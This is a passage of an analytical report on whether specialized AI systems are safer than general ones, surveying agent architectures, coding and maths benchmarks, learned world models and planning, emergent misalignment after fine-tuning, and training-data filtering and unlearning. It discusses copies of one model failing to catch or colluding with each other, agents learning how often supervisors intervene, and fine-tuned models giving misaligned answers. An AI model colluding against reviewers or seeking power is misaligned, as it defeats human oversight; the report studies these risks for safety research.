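*Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that systems with many components are now dominant, and takes this as a sign that AI is developing in the direction Drexler anticipated. Many current products do divide up their work. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes frameworks with separate planners, executors and reviewers. But it also says that one advantage of general agents is that a company can use the same one with different tools and in different departments.

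Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of general-purpose models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. They excluded agents built for a single domain, such as legal analysis, so their results do not show how common those are. Among the agents they studied, a planner and a reviewer in the same product are likely to run on closely related models, or even the same one.

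These products organize work much as Drexler pictured, but they lack the protection that Carlsmith hoped to get from specialization. If a company instructs a general-purpose model to review contracts, it restricts the model's deployment but not its capabilities, so the model can still write malware. A badly set permission or a cleverly worded input might lead the model to use these other abilities, which a truly specialized model would not have.

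Copies may also be bad at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose a planner makes a serious mistake in 10% of its plans. If a reviewer independently misses 10% of those mistakes, only 1% of all plans would get through with a serious mistake. If the reviewer were a copy that missed exactly the same mistakes as the planner, all 10% would get through. Copies with different instructions would probably fall somewhere in between.

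In 2023 Drexler argued that people could reliably prevent collusion if systems had different capabilities, knowledge and roles, and if critics did not remember earlier dealings. A developer can instruct copies of one model to take different roles and can withhold memory from them, but the copies still have the same underlying capabilities. Tomašev and colleagues see this similarity as an advantage, because agents that share a base model are less likely to work against each other. The similarity would be harmful if the agents shared a flawed objective. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a group of copies of a single agent as the extreme case of coordination toward a goal.

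Some research systems are closer to the original proposal. *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the example of Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The databases cannot plan, but a general-purpose model still decides how to use them.

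## How specialized systems compare with general ones

Developers are more likely to build specialized systems if they give up little by doing so. Carlsmith's report lists advantages of both kinds of system. Developers can optimize a specialized system more heavily for its one function, and they have far more freedom to shape an AI system for a task than an employer has to shape a person. A general system is easier to adapt and coordinate, and it can be cheaper to create and store than a collection of specialized ones.

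Generality may help most where data are scarce. Nobody has records of millions of people designing railway systems, so an AI system may have to learn broad skills from other material before it can design one. Carlsmith's example was GPT-3, which OpenAI first trained to predict text of all kinds and later tuned for coding. Developers still make many specialized language models this way, so comparisons of specialized and general models often measure how much extra training on one subject helps. Because a tuned model usually keeps many of its other abilities, these comparisons rarely measure how much performance suffers when those abilities are left out.

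### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares a general system with one that OpenAI built specifically for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI gives contestants six programming problems worth 600 points in total and lets them submit up to 50 solutions to each.

OpenAI built the specialized system, o1-ioi, by training its general reasoning model o1 further on programming problems. Engineers also wrote a procedure for choosing its answers. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs and ran them on test inputs. It then grouped the programs that produced the same outputs and submitted the most promising ones. It scored 213 points in the live contest, which put it near the middle of the field. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average.

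OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same submission limit. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, although it wrote only about 1,000 candidate solutions per problem and engineers had given it no elaborate contest strategy. It had learned some strategies of its own in training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

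Results on the contest website CodeForces were similar. Extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the engineers' procedure raised it to 2214, for a total gain of 541 points from specialization. The newer general model o3 soon reached 2724, which is 510 points higher. A specialist's lead can therefore be brief, but these results don't show that a general model would beat a specialist made with equal resources, because o3 also had more training than o1-ioi.

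A later experiment at the chip company Nvidia gives a better idea of what tuning adds. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) tuned a small and a large general model on contest problems. The tuned versions' names end in "CC". The table gives each model's percentage score with one attempt per problem on the 2025 IOI, the 2025 ICPC world finals (a university contest), and LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult contest problems.

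| Model | Type | IOI | ICPC | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30 billion parameters | General | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | Tuned for contests | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion parameters | General | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | Tuned for contests | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

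Tuning brought the small model roughly level with a general model 18 times its size. It helped the large model much less, partly because it was already strong and partly because Nvidia gave it less extra training. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beat both tuned models on all three tests. The tuned models also depended on a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the worked solutions they learned from.

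Nvidia then prepared a version of the large model for the 2026 IOI. In an unofficial run under the contest's time and submission limits, it scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system used up to 760 graphics processors and repeatedly revised its solutions based on their scores. This time the model was trained on solutions from GLM-5.2. Given one attempt at each of the previous year's problems, the model scored 59.4% before Nvidia compressed it to run faster, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. Much of the system's success therefore came from making and revising many attempts, which a developer could also do with a general model.

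### Mathematics

General models overtook specialized ones in competition mathematics within a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had nine hours in total.

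At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical problem-solving, which made it somewhat specialized, but it did not need a separate system for geometry.

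In 2026, AI systems moved from contests to major research problems. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the 1970s. Both companies mainly build general-purpose models, though the models behind these results may have had extra training in mathematics.

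These results can take a lot of computation. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent would do in about a century. A specialized system might one day find similar proofs with less computation, but someone would have to build it before general models came to need less too.

Specialized software is still useful for checking proofs. Lean's proof checker only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, and it does this more reliably than a language model. A general model can use the checker as a tool, so mathematicians don't have to choose between them.

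### Protein structure and weather

Specialized systems do best at scientific predictions whose inputs and outputs have a fixed form. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. In a blind competition in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, which can take months or years to make.

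Specialized systems have similar advantages in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was trained on about four decades of weather records. It can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from its own machine-learning system in February 2025. The Centre estimates that this system uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast than its physics-based model.

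These comparisons are with laboratory methods and physical simulations, so they don't directly measure the advantage over a general-purpose language model. But a language model that needs a protein structure can run AlphaFold, much as Biomni runs its specialized tools, and would gain little from predicting the position of each atom itself. Progress in general models may therefore increase the use of these systems rather than replace them.

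### A small agent that directs a larger model

Faraday, an AI agent for scientific research, appears to be a small specialized system that outperforms much larger general models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Inherent built it from Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters.

In each task, Faraday had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper without seeing the original. It had an hour and a share of one graphics processor, so it often had to design a smaller version of the experiment. Inherent trained it on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers, then tested it on 68 from papers that applied AI to other sciences. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

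However, Faraday used GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5 has 5 trillion parameters, which would make it about 185 times as large as Faraday. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn to direct a large one well, but not that it could do the work alone. Faraday's size is also a poor guide to the cost of running the whole system. The original Qwen model had the same coding tool and still scored worst of all the agents, so the training did make a difference.

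The scores also came from an AI judge whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30, so the task is hard to judge. Experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had picked cases in which the AI judge strongly favored Faraday. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether experts would prefer Faraday's work on average.

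Faraday is specialized in what it does well, but its abilities are not narrow, since it can search the internet, run commands and direct several coding agents at once. Falck and colleagues instead see a safety benefit in having a weaker model whose reasoning people can read supervise a stronger one.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft has publicly favored domain-specific systems, partly for safety. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft AI, announced a new research team there and proposed advanced systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He argues that a series of such systems would be easier to align and contain than one system that can do everything.

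The essay's examples show how difficult it is to keep a system to one domain. Suleyman names three applications: medicine, clean energy and a personal AI companion. Medicine is a fairly clear domain, but the companion would help people learn, work and organize their lives, which makes it a general assistant. The energy systems would design materials, manage supply chains and contribute to fusion research.

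Even the medical example relies on general models. Suleyman cites MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. MAI-DxO is a procedure that makes a language model act as a panel of physicians, and Microsoft got its best results by running it on OpenAI's o3. In one configuration it reached 80% accuracy while spending 70% less on medical tests than o3 did without the procedure. Specialization saved money, but the system still had all of o3's other abilities.

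Microsoft's later models follow the same pattern. In *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, discusses building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. In October 2026 the company announced MAI-Base-2, a base model it can use to develop others. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, according to the Chinese news report *微软AI负责人* (凤凰网, 2026). Tuning it for hospitals or banks would not necessarily remove its other abilities.

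Suleyman concedes in the 2025 essay that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and he calls for companies and governments to coordinate. The essay doesn't estimate how much performance or revenue Microsoft would lose by keeping to its limits. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* does report his estimate that competing at all would cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade.

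Microsoft's other statements about cost are mostly about efficiency. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff Microsoft had trained MAI-Base-2 with a quarter of the computing power OpenAI used for a comparable model. Microsoft also claims that its coding model, MAI Code 2, achieves 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) notes a steep drop on another coding test, SWE-Atlas. If that drop is typical, the saving depends on how closely customers' work resembles the tests the model does well on.

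### Which tasks suit a specialized system

A specialized system saves money only if it handles enough tasks to recover its development cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that a general model costs $1 per task, while a specialist costs $1 million to develop and 5 cents per task to run. The specialist saves 95 cents per task and pays for itself after about 1.05 million tasks. If competition cuts the general model's price to 10 cents, the saving falls to 5 cents per task, and recovering the investment takes 20 million tasks.

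Small differences in accuracy can matter as much as price. Suppose the general model succeeds at 80% of tasks and the specialist at 76.8%, which is 96% of the general model's rate. The specialist fails 32 more times in every thousand tasks. If each failure costs $30 to fix, the extra failures add an average of 96 cents per task, which cancels the original saving. If people can fix each failure for $1, they add only about 3 cents per task, and the specialist is still far cheaper.

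Specialization therefore has the fewest drawbacks when a task stays the same, comes up often, has plenty of training data and has a clear measure of success. Weather forecasting and protein prediction meet all these conditions, and specialization in them both improves performance and reduces cost. Contest programming and mathematics also have clear measures of success, but they draw on broad reasoning skills that improve with each generation of general models. A specialized model in these fields may be worth having for a while, especially if it is small, but its developers must keep retraining it to keep it competitive.

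The disadvantage of specialized systems is greatest for jobs that change often or combine many skills. To reproduce a scientific result, an agent has to understand the paper, choose an affordable experiment, write the software and judge whether the outcome supports the original claim. Faraday's developers specialized its judgment but left most of the coding to a general model. It would be even harder to specialize a system for running a company, because each decision is made in different circumstances and may take years to show results.

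Unfortunately, specialized systems are often best suited to jobs in which a general system would have little need to plan or understand people. Weather forecasting requires neither ability, but a chief executive's work requires both, so someone who wants to automate that work would give up much more by accepting a narrow system.

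## Whether narrow training prevents broad planning and strategic awareness

Specialization makes an AI system safer only if the system lacks the abilities its developers meant to leave out. For power-seeking, the most important of these are agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system trained for one task may still acquire them, because training rewards good performance and developers do not directly choose which abilities the system uses to achieve it.

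Narrow training might produce a system that plans or one that follows simpler rules. The system might learn a model of the world or only useful associations. Any world model might cover only the task, or also include people and what the system could do with power over them. AlphaGo, for example, plans well but models only the board.

### Planning and awareness as byproducts

Carlsmith gives several reasons why planning and strategic awareness might develop unintentionally. Planning is useful for so many purposes that heavy training might produce it even on a task that does not seem to need it, such as predicting text, and the designers might not be able to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking information. For example, a system that schedules repairs in a data center could work out from the repair records when the building is empty.

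Carlsmith gives these possibilities less weight than the simpler point that people will want systems that plan and understand their situation. He also warns that people have often wrongly assumed that an AI system needs the same abilities a human would use for a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, had managed with little understanding of what was happening beyond the road. It can also be hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it plans ahead. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith considered it an open question whether it represents their long-term consequences.

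### What a capable agent must learn about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain agents must learn a model of their environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state it is in. It also assumes that each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

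The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also allow several sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a depth n, the agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

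An observer can work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a supervisor pauses a warehouse robot half the time when it enters a loading bay, and restarts it later. The observer tells the robot to enter the bay 100 times and to succeed at one of two bets: that it will be paused at most 40 times, or that it will be paused more than 40 times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot bets on more than 40. The observer then repeats the question with higher cutoffs. The robot switches to the other bet at about 50, which reveals that the chance of a pause is about 50 in 100. It may switch slightly early or late, because near the cutoff both bets are about equally good and choosing the worse one barely lowers its chance of success.

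The observer can estimate how often the supervisor intervenes from the robot's choices alone, so any training that taught the robot to choose well must also have taught it roughly how often the supervisor intervenes.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the observer's estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives this limit for several cases.

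| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.0067 |

Making the goals about 100 times deeper makes the limit on error ten times tighter. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. But the agent can remain ignorant of rare events. In the last row, the possible error is nearly seven times the probability, so a robot whose supervisor intervened once in 1,000 visits might have learned nothing about the interventions. The proof also leaves out permanent shutdown, because it assumes the agent can always get back to where it was.

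Agents whose goals concern only the next state do not need a world model, though they could still learn one. Such an agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices place no limits on how likely any individual action is to work.

In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy the regret bound, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that see only part of their environment and, if their failure rate is below one half, to agents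 that sometimes act at random.

These results apply only to the environment in which the agent pursues its goals. An agent that could bring about any long sequence of positions on a Go board would need a model of the board, but would not need to know that people built the computer it runs on. The results also concern agents that can achieve many different goals, whereas AlphaGo has only the goal of winning. As Richens and colleagues point out, the results do not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

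An agent trained for a single task may have a poor model of its environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of agent that build an explicit internal model, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of the three could perform well even when their models predicted badly. When the agents learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. This is compatible with the proof, because each agent had one task rather than many. The parts of an agent that choose its actions may also contain information that its explicit model lacks.

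### World models in networks trained on games

Researchers can use a probe to look for a world model inside a network. A probe is a small program trained to read some fact, such as what is on a square of a game board, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal activity and see whether the network's behavior changes to match.

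In the best-known example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate across games with any opening was still 0.02%.

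A probe could read the contents of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered that activity so that the probe reported a different color on one square, and the model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven other language models also learned the layout of the board.

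Other experiments suggest that such models may contain little more than the training task needs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It did so accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between sets of solar systems. When they adapted Othello models to new tasks, those models also tended to group positions by which moves were legal rather than by what was on the board.

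What a network learns can depend on details of its training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes a network that learned to fit ellipses to planets' orbits when it was given a long stretch of each planet's path. It learned something like Newton's laws only when the researchers limited it to two positions at a time. Both versions could predict orbits, so a developer who looked only at their predictions might not have known which model each had learned.

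### Planning in networks trained on games

Narrow training can also produce planning that nobody built in. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally uses a neural network to help it search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network without the search, so that it chose each move in a single pass. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. A probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activations with 92% accuracy.

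The network also relied on this information. When Jenner and colleagues disturbed its activity on the square where that later move would land, the probability it gave to the correct first move fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Disturbing most other squares had much less effect. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results do not show that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead, but that this varied greatly with the position.

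More detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards alone and had no built-in model of the game. They trained probes to read from the agent's internal activations which way, if any, it would next push a box from each square. Together, the probes' readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

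Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent follow a plan they had chosen. They designed puzzles with a short solution and a long one, and altered activity in the agent's network to favor the long one. The agent took the long route in 56–99% of attempts, depending on the type of puzzle and the part of the network they changed. With random changes of a similar size, it took the long route in only 4–34% of attempts.

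The agent also improved its routes and solved more puzzles when it had a few extra time steps before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such agents sometimes paced around the board of their own accord, which gave them time to settle on a plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism to 59 components that store the planned routes and to connections between them that represent how each move changes a position. Erasing the information these components carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other components cut it by only 10.5%. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after the researchers strengthened the connections.

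These agents learned to plan without being designed to, which supports Carlsmith's point about byproducts, but their plans concerned only the game. The researchers did not look for knowledge of people, but the agents had almost nothing to learn it from. A network might learn from records of expert games which mistakes people tend to make at Othello, but not that people own computers and can switch them off.

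### Narrow tasks that involve people

Few valuable jobs are as self-contained as a board game. A system trained from scratch to trade shares works with prices that depend on other people's decisions. A system trained to negotiate has to predict how people will react to an offer, and one trained to break into computers has to deal with the people who defend them. If such a system can achieve a wide range of long-term goals in its environment, the proof by Richens and colleagues suggests that it will have to learn how those people behave, even though it would still be specialized by most definitions.

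Training data can have the same effect. Carlsmith's cancer-research system might do only medical research, but it would probably learn from scientific papers, which mention hospitals, funding, regulators and laboratory software. The system might never need this information, and it would know much less about power than a system trained on the whole internet, but a developer could not assume that it knew nothing about power.

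How much a narrow system learns about people depends on its environment and data as well as on the number of tasks it performs. Training a system to negotiate better would probably teach it more about people, but training AlphaFold to be more accurate is unlikely to, because it learns only from data about proteins.

### Fine-tuning starts from broad knowledge

Most specialized language models are general-purpose models that developers have fine-tuned for a particular task, so they start with what the general model learned from an enormous amount of text about companies, governments, computers and AI. Carlsmith points out that training on so much text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. Fine-tuning the model to review contracts would erase little of what it knows, although developers can try to filter the original training data or remove knowledge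 afterward.

A general model may also be able to plan before anyone fine-tunes it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan ahead within a single line of text. That is a very short plan, but such models were originally meant only to predict the next piece of text. More recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they have much more room to plan.

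A network trained from scratch on Sokoban would learn only about boxes and walls. A general model fine-tuned to play the game might solve the same puzzles, but it could probably still explain what a data center is and why someone might want to control one. Narrow fine-tuning therefore would not show that the general model was unable to seek power.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations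 for extreme sports, sometimes with only a very small adjustment to the model.

The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

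But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and it was generally worse in larger models. The models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Developers who cannot stop partway can make each training step smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment in models available only through a company's online service.

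Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate for the same set of answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold. A model that gives bad answers may also have become less capable in general, and a single rate does not separate this from misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would change. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

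Emergent misalignment is mainly a change in how a model uses abilities it already has. A network trained from scratch only on flawed code could not start giving alarming answers about politics, because it would have learned nothing about politics. A general model has learned about politics, and fine-tuning it on code can change how it uses that knowledge. The experiments do not show that fine-tuned models go on to seek power, since giving an alarming answer is very different from carrying out a plan. The training material was also deliberately bad, so a model fine-tuned on sound contracts might not change in this way.

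### Whether training in one subject improves others

Fine-tuning can also affect abilities outside its subject, although the results depend on the method. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared small language models trained only on ordinary text with models also trained on code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%. This experiment tested original training rather than fine-tuning, and code was only part of the training data.

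Huan and colleagues studied more specialized training in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They evaluated over 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. The model also improved at other kinds of task when it learned by trial and error from rewards, but it often lost some of its general abilities when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

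Imitation might therefore make a model somewhat narrower, while training by reward might make it a better planner in general. This would be a problem for a developer who wanted a model that was excellent at mathematics but poor at strategy, because training by reward is one of the main ways to improve models at mathematics. The experiments are too small to show how strong the effect would be in the most capable models.

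### Testing more capable systems

None of the game experiments tested a system nearly as capable as the ones Carlsmith worries about. Researchers could extend them by training increasingly capable systems on the same narrow task and adding something to the environment that matters for power but not for the task. In Sokoban, this might be a supervisor who sometimes pauses the game, or a switch that gives the agent more time to think. Researchers could then use probes to see whether the stronger agents represented the supervisor or switch more accurately, and alter those representations to see whether the agents used them. If the representations improved even though they didn't help with the puzzles, researchers would have more reason to expect strategic awareness as a byproduct of narrow training. The either-or questions from the proof by Richens and colleagues could provide a separate check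 for any agent that accepts a wide range of goals.

For fine-tuned models, the most useful comparison is between the same model before and after fine-tuning, on tasks unrelated to the one it was fine-tuned for. Researchers should also briefly retrain the model on any ability that seems to have disappeared, because an ability that returns quickly was probably never gone. To study emergent misalignment, they could compare models trained on good and bad material about the same subject, test each model at several points during training, and score the answers with more than one judge.

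Failing to find a world model is weaker evidence than finding one. When Li and colleagues tried the simplest kind of probe on their Othello model, it misread more than 20% of the squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A more complex probe recovered the board state. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the model recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white, and that the simple kind of probe worked when it looked for this. Othello has 64 squares with three possible contents each, and researchers knew what they were looking for. They would have a much harder time ruling out that a system trained on medical papers had some idea of what it could do with more computing power.

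## Removing abilities from a general model and keeping them out

A general-purpose model has far more knowledge than most jobs require. Developers who want a model to lack certain abilities can filter its training text. They can also remove an ability from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning, or train a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the network and then delete that part. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on knowledge related to weapons, where the relevant text is fairly easy to recognize. Power-seeking draws on a much wider range of abilities. With any of these methods, the model can still acquire the missing ability when people give it new documents, tools or training.

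### Filtering text before training

To filter training data, a developer needs the full text collection and some labeled examples of the unwanted subject. A program scores each document, the developer discards those that score above a chosen threshold, and the model learns from the rest. Scoring takes computation, and the filter also removes some harmless text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that might help someone make a weapon out of a model's training data. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents. A small language model then reviewed the rest, except in the strictest version of the filter, which discarded them all without review. Even with the review, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

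"Deep Ignorance" describes several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of them, text about dangerous biology was filtered out of the training data. When these filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on that biology. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They still learned little of the missing subject when trained further on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Protections added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much.

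O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this a high barrier in itself, since each attempt took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good text to be harder to obtain. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and a medium-sized model's score on a test of related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so this is weak evidence about models that know it well. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

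The same experiment showed how hard it is to choose a classifier. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate at spotting harmful text in artificial documents. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data, the weapons score of the model trained on that data rose slightly instead of falling.

Discarding a whole document is wasteful if only a few sentences are unwanted, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. They used the internal features of a larger model to label medical words in sample documents, then trained a small classifier on the labels and ran it over the whole collection. In one version, they left the flagged words in the text but did not train their models to predict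 them. In the other, they replaced each flagged word with a blank.

When trained with blanks, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered out instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The model trained with blanks scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal in biology, and no worse in other subjects. The classifier mislabeled 11% of tokens, and a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold for removing text could make up for poor accuracy, but it also removed more useful text.

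Losing useful text may matter more as training runs grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models can learn something even from very noisy text, which is a reason to discard less of it. The study was about filtering for quality rather than safety, but losing the same text might hurt the model in either case.

Many companies already filter training data for safety, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of how they do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Developers of biological models have removed more specific data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect animals,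 plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts with a trained model and two sets of text, one on the unwanted subject and one on subjects worth keeping. In a common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model a little further, pushing its internal activity toward a random pattern when it processes unwanted text and keeping that activity unchanged for other text. This costs far less than training a new model, but the change may not last.

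Before anyone retrains the model, methods of this kind can work about as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which reroutes the model's internal activity on unwanted text. It did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on questions where the model could not compare the answers.

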